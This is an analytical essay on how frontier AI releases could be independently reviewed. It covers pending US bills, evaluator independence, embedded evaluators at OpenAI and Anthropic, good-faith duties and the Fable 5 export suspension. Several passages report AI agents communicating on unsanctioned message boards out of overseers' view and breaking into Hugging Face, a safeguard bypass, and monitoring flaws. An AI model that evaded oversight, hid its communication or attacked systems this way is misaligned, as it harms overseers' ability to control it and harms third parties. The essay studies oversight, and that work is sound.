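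Regulations might close part of the gap. The Act requires the Under Secretary to write rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", and officials could use this to make some fixes compulsory. However, the phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing IVOs, so a developer could argue in court that it refers only to the reviewers' mistakes. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and a developer whose framework fell below them would face fines and possibly a court order. This would help if the framework left out a required topic, but less if it covered every topic and the safeguards were weak.

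The published report might still influence the developer. Customers could postpone purchases and insurers could raise premiums. The Act leaves general state laws in place, so if attackers later used the hole, their victims could sue the developer and point out that it had released the model after a written warning. These pressures are strongest when readers can understand the problem. The developer may sensibly redact details that would help attackers, but customers may then learn only that the IVO had "concerns about safeguards".

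A modest amendment would make the Act much more useful in ordinary cases. It could let the Under Secretary require a specific fix by a specific date when an IVO finds safeguards inadequate, and limit the model to vetted customers until then. Officials could require a six-week repair without claiming that a catastrophe was imminent, and the developer could appeal.

### Who could stop the release?

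The table compares the main designs. For a new agency, Congress would have to settle several of the details.

| Design | Who chooses the reviewer? | Who pays? | What does it review? | How long does it take? | Who has the last word on release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Not specified; the board would include independent experts | Mostly industry | Each frontier model | Up to 30 days | The developer at first; later, the body |
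| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The companies | Presumably the companies | Not settled; it would set standards for tests and certify auditors | Not announced | The developer, unless members agree otherwise |
| Amodei's agency | The federal government | Presumably taxpayers | Frontier models | For Congress to decide | The agency |
| American AI Security Act | Congress, by naming the NSA | Presumably taxpayers | Each covered model before release | 30 days, possibly 60 | Generally the NSA, unless the government misses the deadline |
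| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | The developer | The company's safeguards as a whole | A report at least every six months | The developer, unless a catastrophe is imminent; then the Secretary of Commerce, subject to a court |

Only Amodei's agency, the NSA and the later version of Hassabis's body could hold back the model in the simple case. The FRONTIER Act's reviewers could not, but the Act would probably give outsiders the best continuing view of a developer's safeguards, because its reviewers would have access to unredacted records and staff throughout the year. A body that first sees a finished model 30 days before release would know much less about how the company built it and has been using it.

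Congress could combine IVOs with a small agency. An IVO would monitor each developer year-round and tell the agency when a new model needed closer review, and the agency could order a short delay. The agency would then need fewer specialists of its own, and the IVO's warnings could lead to a delay even when no catastrophe was imminent. But a lenient IVO could fail to flag models that need review, so the agency would also need the right to select some models itself.

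### Progress in Congress

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe AI models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By 29 September, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

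Bills from individual senators also failed to advance. In mid-September, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, and failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. This is probably the mandatory-review bill that the Senate reportedly blocked on 29 September. Unanimous consent lets the Senate act quickly without a recorded vote, but a single senator can stop it, so a failed request is weak evidence of how many senators would support a bill in an ordinary vote.

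On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for legislation to tighten the rules, and pointed to their recent decisions to hold back models (Grande, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, 2026).

Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). This should help Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor rewriting the FRONTIER Act, get a hearing for her version. But President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republican votes.

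## What makes a review body independent?

A reviewer who tells a developer to wait six weeks may lose its business, even if she belongs to a separate company.

Independence is easier to judge one part at a time, because most parts are facts that someone can look up in a contract or a CV. A developer that selects its own reviewer can avoid strict ones without asking for a favourable report. Payment and any other business between the two companies also matter. A firm that earns $1 million from reviewing a developer and $50 million from reselling its software could lose $51 million if it displeases the developer. The reviewer also needs protection against dismissal, at least until it has finished its report.

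A review body's independence depends partly on what it may see, whether it may publish its conclusions without the developer's consent, and whether it may tell readers when the developer has removed something. Its staff's careers can also affect its independence. An evaluator who used to work for the developer may find it hard to criticise former colleagues, and one who hopes to work there has a reason to soften criticism.

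On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter that set a minimum standard for evaluators working inside AI companies. According to The Straits Times article *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted no frontier developer to own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or tie the evaluator's reward to its findings. A developer could meet this standard and still choose its evaluator and pay it a fixed fee, and an experiment in India suggests that this could be a serious problem.

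### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that were likely to pollute heavily had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. Working with the regulator, they divided 473 factories at random into two groups. Factories in one group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers made three changes:

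- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- A second team repeated some of the measurements, and the auditors didn't know in advance which ones.

In the second year, auditors in this group could also earn more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 per cent actually did. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from using more honest firms.

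Pollution also fell, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the factories differed from each other). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the most because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Truthful reports seem to have reduced pollution because an official could act on them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology makes a similar point about AI in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), saying that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools, such as a duty to fix what the testers find.

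The researchers introduced their changes together, so the results can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller improvement.

### A few developers and a few evaluators

Gujarat had hundreds of factories to share among its auditors, while frontier AI has a handful of developers and not many more qualified evaluators. Random assignment could still remove an evaluator's temptation to write a lenient report in order to win more work. Suppose an official randomly picks one of four evaluators for each developer every year. Each evaluator then has a 25 per cent chance of getting a particular developer, whatever it wrote last time. However, it has a 76 per cent chance of getting that developer at least once in the next five years, so it may still want to stay on good terms with the developer's staff.

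A bigger difficulty with choosing AI evaluators at random is that they are not interchangeable. One may specialise in biological weapons and another in the inner workings of models. If only one organisation can answer a question well, there are no others to choose from.

Repeat checks would partly work for AI. A second team could rerun a test on a saved copy of the model and expose an evaluator that had invented a result. But the limit in Gujarat was a number, so a second instrument could show that the first reading was false. Whether safeguards are adequate is a matter of judgment, and a second opinion can't show that the first was dishonest. This would also make it hard to pay evaluators for accuracy.

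Central payment would probably transfer best to AI. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay assessors. Anthropic also says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. If contributions were voluntary and five developers gave equal amounts, one that disliked a report could withdraw a fifth of the budget. A compulsory levy would prevent that, and there is a precedent in accounting. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and gave it the power to collect fees from those companies.

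### Boeing's certifiers

The Boeing employees who certified much of the 737 MAX had more expertise and better access than any outsider could have. The Federal Aviation Administration once appointed individual engineers at manufacturers, and they reported directly to the agency. By the time of the MAX, Boeing selected the engineers who acted on the agency's behalf, and they reported to Boeing managers.

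In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the new flight-control software activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. A 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee found that several Boeing engineers who represented the Federal Aviation Administration knew about this result, but found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of engineers in this role. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

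The same system certified many aircraft that flew safely, so we can't conclude that every employee who certifies an employer's product will stay silent. But the agency relied on employees whose managers had a delivery schedule to meet, and it had no good way of knowing what those employees had left out. An AI regulator that accepted test results from a developer's own safety team would be in much the same position.

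Congress responded fairly modestly at the end of 2020. The engineers stayed on Boeing's payroll, but the FAA gained the power to approve or reject each one, and managers who interfered with their work could face fines. A government could do something similar for AI without hiring hundreds of specialists. This would not remove the career pressure on engineers, because an engineer protected by the agency will still want promotion from the company.

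### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

AI developers have also created bodies within their corporate structures to restrain management. Some of these have more formal power than any outside evaluator.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company, could dismiss its chief executive and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Three of its six members did not work for OpenAI. On 17 November, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Many employees had money at stake as well as loyalty, because they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

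The episode is an imperfect test of safety oversight, because a law firm that later investigated for OpenAI concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal. The board also explained its decision badly. Still, its legal power over the chief executive was of little use once the staff and the main investor could take the company's value elsewhere. A power to delay one release by six weeks might be easier to use, because fewer people would resign over it.

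OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, under an agreement the company made with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat on the committee when the company created it in 2024, but he left within months, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. But when the new structure began, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they had to both judge safety and oversee the business.

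There is no publicly known case of the committee stopping a release against management's wishes. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, but outsiders can't tell whether the committee ordered this, approved it or merely learned of it. The committee also depends on staff to recognise a problem and report it. According to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from the campaign group Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed as early as May 2026 that agents were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand its significance before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Even a committee with full legal power to intervene could not have acted on that information without receiving it.

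### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors after consulting it. Special shares let them elect some of Anthropic's directors, rising in stages to a majority. The trustees can't order a delay. In the simple case, they would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive, and six weeks would probably be too short for that.

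The Trust appointed Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, to Anthropic's board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Neither was a specialist in AI safety, although directors who have run large companies may be better at questioning a chief executive. The trustees have had less visible influence on safety decisions. Under Anthropic's policy, the board was to consult the Trust before approving changes to the policy. The trustees did not publicly object when the company dropped its unconditional safety pledge in February 2026.

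The terms Anthropic announced in 2023 also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' commitments, argued in 2024 that outsiders couldn't tell how much power the Trust had, because Anthropic had not published the size of the majority required. The company presented this provision as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, which is reasonable for a new kind of institution. But it also lets shareholders remove a check that might reduce their profits.

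A power that nobody has visibly used is hard to interpret. Managers may behave well because they expect the board or Trust to step in otherwise, or they may have learned that it won't. Either company could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing each year how many deployment decisions its oversight body examined, what conditions it set and how often management disagreed.

### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

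On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its embedded evaluations. Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
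- Strong tests do not provoke them to try.
- They have not tried during internal use.
- If they did, their reasoning would give them away.

Apollo can see relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI's safety committee can read the full reports and question the evaluators directly, so it at least has a source of information other than management.

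OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what it learns from those interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers knew about the hole in the safeguards a month before they said so. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could not publish what the engineer had said. It could tell readers that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions.

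The other agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained with rewards for success, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the tests OpenAI runs on models after training, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models as they train, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi says Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire refused when OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire's owners are not simply after money.

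None of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of embedded evaluators as Amodei first described them. The closest is a follow-on study of how test results affect release decisions, which Transluce and OpenAI hope to start in early 2027. thezvi also considers the access well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised, as do three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed after accusing them of mishandling information in connection with outside safety work. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

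### Anthropic's version

Anthropic has given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in a few narrow categories. METR can dispute these redactions publicly without revealing what they cover.

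Anthropic has placed only METR in this top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can also challenge. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the bottom tier for now.

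| Agreement | Does the developer pay? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Yes | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Yes | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | No, but it may accept computing credits | One training run, until the parties agree on a second study |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No, but it may accept computing credits | No public results on internal-only models |
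| METR at Anthropic | No | No access to model architecture |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Yes | Narrower access and publication rights than METR |

Faculty, the last name in the table, is the AI business of the consulting company Accenture and was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic announced. Anthropic funds the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, as Tom's Guide points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That appears to breach the researchers' minimum standard, which ruled out other significant business. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators, which include holding no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic, et l'entreprise ne pourra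 pas les*. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic for survival, but the managers who run the partnership may well care about keeping it.

METR refuses payment from AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free access and computing credits. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's finances probably helped it negotiate. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it did not have to accept bad terms.

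Publication rights were the hardest part of those negotiations. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*. Anthropic disputes that this was true of all its discussions. In a pilot at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had accepted much tighter terms. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI's staff accompanied the two researchers on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

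The terms have therefore improved quickly, but only because the developers agreed to the changes. Each company chose its own evaluators. At OpenAI the work lasts weeks or months, so if the company dislikes an evaluator's report, it can decline to renew the agreement rather than dismiss the evaluator. A law or a contract with a third party could fix the length of the work in advance and let someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

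### Does independence cost expertise?

Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, used to work for them, or work closely with people who do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, argues that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their own systems well. A strict rule against past ties to developers would exclude many of the best evaluators. METR, for example, grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and later served as one of Anthropic's first trustees.

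The objection is right about knowledge but has little bearing on who should choose, pay or dismiss the reviewer. A developer's engineers can explain how a safeguard works without deciding whether it is good enough, much as a company's accountants answer an auditor's questions without signing the audit. Paying reviewers centrally would not reduce the expertise available, and giving them the right to publish might attract experts, since researchers like to publish.

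Outsiders can also learn quickly when they get access. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood found new weaknesses in the company's monitoring within three weeks. They had access to the company's code and documents, and some of its technical staff helped them, so the result supports giving evaluators more access rather than replacing them with insiders.

Independence and expertise do conflict in rules about evaluators' careers, but these rules need not be severe. A review body could bar evaluators from judging a company they had left within the past two years but let them judge its rivals. With five developers, an engineer who had just left one could still review the other four, although someone would have to check that she didn't favour her old employer by being hard on its competitors. Future jobs are a harder problem because AI companies can pay far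 more than a nonprofit. American law makes senior members of an audit team wait a year before taking certain finance jobs at the company they audited. A similar wait for AI evaluators would be tolerable if the review body paid them for it, but an unpaid year would discourage good people from applying.

Developers also worry that independent evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. According to The Indian Express' sources, the companies discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and preventing those embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second idea seems reasonable for individuals but less so for whole organisations, since a body that sees only one developer can't compare it with the rest. METR separates its teams. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information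 to a closed group within the organisation.

The worry has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But developers already accept a larger risk of the same kind when they employ engineers to build models. Those engineers know far more than any evaluator, and California law generally lets them leave for a competitor. It would be odd for developers to refuse the smaller risk of letting evaluators check the models.

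## What does good faith require, and how can it be checked?

An independent reviewer can judge only the evidence she receives. In the simple case, the developer might accept a strict reviewer whom it can't dismiss, then leave its testers' report on the hole out of the files it sends her. She would then approve the release honestly but mistakenly. A regulator can undermine the arrangement too, for example by using a power over dangerous models to punish a company that has criticised the president.

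Specific promises don't fully prevent this, because nobody can list in advance every fact a developer might withhold or every bad reason an official might act on. Courts have long dealt with the same problem in ordinary contracts through a general duty of good faith, which means using one's rights and discretion honestly and for the purpose for which they were given.

### What the courts require

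In the United States, the usual starting point is section 205 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law that the American Law Institute published in 1981. It gives every party to a contract a duty of good faith and fair dealing in carrying out and enforcing the contract. The official comments connect good faith with the parties' common purpose and justified expectations. Their examples of bad faith include evading the spirit of a bargain, deliberately doing a poor job and abusing a power to specify terms. A developer that promised a misuse test, then gave two junior testers a weekend to do it, would arguably be evading the spirit of its promise, even though it had run the test.

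The Supreme Court of Canada stated a narrower duty in *Bhasin v Hrynew* (2014), holding that parties must not lie to or knowingly mislead each other about matters directly linked to performing their contract. Harish Bhasin sold savings plans for a company called Can-Am, which appointed one of his competitors, Hrynew, to audit its dealers. Can-Am falsely told Bhasin that Hrynew had to keep his business records confidential. It also misled him about its plan to merge his agency into Hrynew's, then declined to renew his contract. The contract allowed Can-Am not to renew, but the court held that its dishonesty breached the duty. The case also shows a risk in Musk's suggestion that rival developers test each other's models, since a rival may not be bound to keep what it learns confidential.

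The court added that honest performance does not include a general duty to disclose. In *C.M. Callow Inc. v Zollinger* (2020), it explained that half-truths, and sometimes silence, can still mislead. A developer might breach the duty of honest performance if it told a reviewer that its safeguards had passed the final round of tests but hid that they had failed the earlier ones. Staying silent about a test nobody had asked about might not be a breach.

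When a contract lets one party make a decision that affects the other, that party may have to decide rationally as well as honestly. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), an engineer had disappeared from an oil tanker in the Atlantic. His contract provided a death benefit unless, in the company's opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. BP concluded that he had probably killed himself and refused to pay his widow. Nobody showed that BP was dishonest, but the UK Supreme Court ruled for her by three to two. The majority held that a rational decision required BP to consider the relevant matters and ignore irrelevant ones. BP had not looked for evidence strong enough to support an explanation as unlikely as suicide. This test suits a review body because a judge can check how a reviewer reached a decision without deciding whether the model is safe.

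These duties apply to contracts, such as a developer's agreement with its evaluator, but a safety framework on the company's website usually isn't a contract. US courts are also reluctant to let good faith override a contract's express terms, so an evaluator who has signed away the right to publish can't expect much help from section 205. The parties would do better to write the duties into their arrangement.

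### What each party owes

A developer should disclose unfavourable results before anyone asks, which is more than *Bhasin* requires. Otherwise it could repeat a test until it got the result it wanted and report only that one. A model with a 30 per cent chance of passing on each attempt has an 83 per cent chance of passing at least once in five. To prevent this, the developer could register each planned test with the reviewer beforehand, as medical researchers register clinical trials, and then account for every one.

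The developer also has to submit the model it will actually release. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and it came second. When the version Meta had released to the public was ranked later, it came thirty-second. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, so this wasn't simple fraud, but users could learn little from the ranking about the model available to them. Finally, the developer has to give the reviewer enough time, although neither may know at the start how much is enough.

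The reviewer's duties follow fairly closely from *Braganza*. She must apply the standard the parties agreed and consider only the evidence relevant to it. If the standard concerns mass-casualty attacks, she can't fail a model because she dislikes the company's military contracts. She must also give reasons, so that the developer or a court can tell whether she kept to the standard.

A regulator should use its power only for the purpose it states, and treat competing companies alike. Its orders can still differ, because models and safeguards differ. But it should ask the same questions about each company's model and be able to explain any differences between its orders from the evidence.

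### What OpenAI opened to outside investigators

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist examine how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes in unusual detail what they could and couldn't see.

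OpenAI let the reviewers speak to nine researchers and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents used. The reviewers had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, bringing the total to six days. They substantially revised their findings each time. A company that mainly wanted to hide the agents' conduct would probably not have invited them back.

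The investigators also checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 board messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The check isn't conclusive, because OpenAI supplied both sets of records, but a company that withheld transcripts would also have had to remove the matching messages to avoid detection.

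The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier set out what a thorough outside investigation would need. The access at OpenAI fell short of those requirements in several ways.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | They could not run the main one; OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either |
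| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the agreed questions left out training |

The scope of the investigation was a more serious limit. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions. These left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how it had conducted its own inquiry, so the investigators examined the agents' conduct closely but hardly examined the company's. Yet according to Not For Private Gain, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and at least one OpenAI team had noticed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* does discuss why the safeguards failed, but *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects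 that the report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning.

OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from the general terms of the engagement. The investigators say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. One that they noted concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach. They admit that it made errors and that they can't rule out that it misled them.

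This doesn't prove that OpenAI narrowed the scope to protect itself. Its staff were still investigating, and a quick account of what the agents had done was useful. But a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objects to OpenAI taking full credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and wants the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has. When that agency investigates an air crash, the manufacturer can contribute facts, but the agency decides what to ask and writes the conclusions. For AI incidents, letting outside investigators choose the questions might be more useful than giving them another thousand transcripts.

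### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was sold to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and switched both models off for everyone.

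The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that he cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, on goods and technology that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

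Mayer Brown accepts that officials had some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported hacking capabilities, but it questions the use of export controls. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's authority to such access. Officials had also never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court on 23 June to overturn the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government withdrew the order a week later.

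Officials gave different reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. The order could have had both purposes, but the second has little to do with exports and would justify restricting American users as well.

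A June executive order invited developers to share new models with the government before release. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't share their models (S&P Global, 2026). Sharing was supposed to be voluntary. If officials use export controls to make it compulsory in practice, they are arguably using that power for a purpose Congress did not authorize.

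It is harder to tell whether the government treated rivals alike. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also reproduce the Amazon report's one demonstration of an attack. If those results are right, the Amazon findings did not distinguish Fable 5 from models that stayed on sale.

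*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter from four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but when a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Officials have not published an explanation that reconciles these facts. They may have had secret evidence, or may have worried more about the underlying model than its safeguards.

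The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, and OpenAI did so, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The official who spoke to Axios claimed that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause as well, and had failed. That would explain why Anthropic received an order instead of a request. However, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Both sources are anonymous and take a side, so a dated record of what officials asked for would be better evidence than either account.

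The two sides were already in dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, and suggests that the department could end the speculation by publishing what the threat is and what steps would remove it. The earlier dispute is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it doesn't prove why Lutnick acted in June.

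The suspension ended in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of the risks they "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to some future models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research.

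Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) points out that even then, it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department, especially about foreign nationals. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, so Anthropic can't have met the concern by keeping foreigners out. The new filter may have removed the danger, or the government may have used the suspension to win promises it had no power to demand. Published reasons would have helped people tell which explanation was right.

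### Checks that could expose bad faith

Access to records works only if the reviewer chooses what to read. A developer should keep its test results, messages about release decisions and old versions of its safeguards for a fixed period, so that the reviewer can ask for any of them. The regulator should also keep a file of its evidence, its first contact with the developer and its comparison of the developer's model with rival models. Some of that file would have to stay secret, but a judge or an inspector general could read it.

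A reviewer can check whether the developer changed the product after approval. If she can examine the released weights, she can compare their *hash* with the hash of the weights she tested. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. This check doesn't cover the filters around the model, which the developer can change separately, so the reviewer should also repeat some tests through ordinary customer accounts. Suppose 10 out of 500 harmful requests got through before release and 40 out of 500 get through afterwards. Chance would very rarely produce such a gap, so the safeguards have almost certainly become weaker. The developer might have weakened them to save money, or because customers complained about too many refusals.

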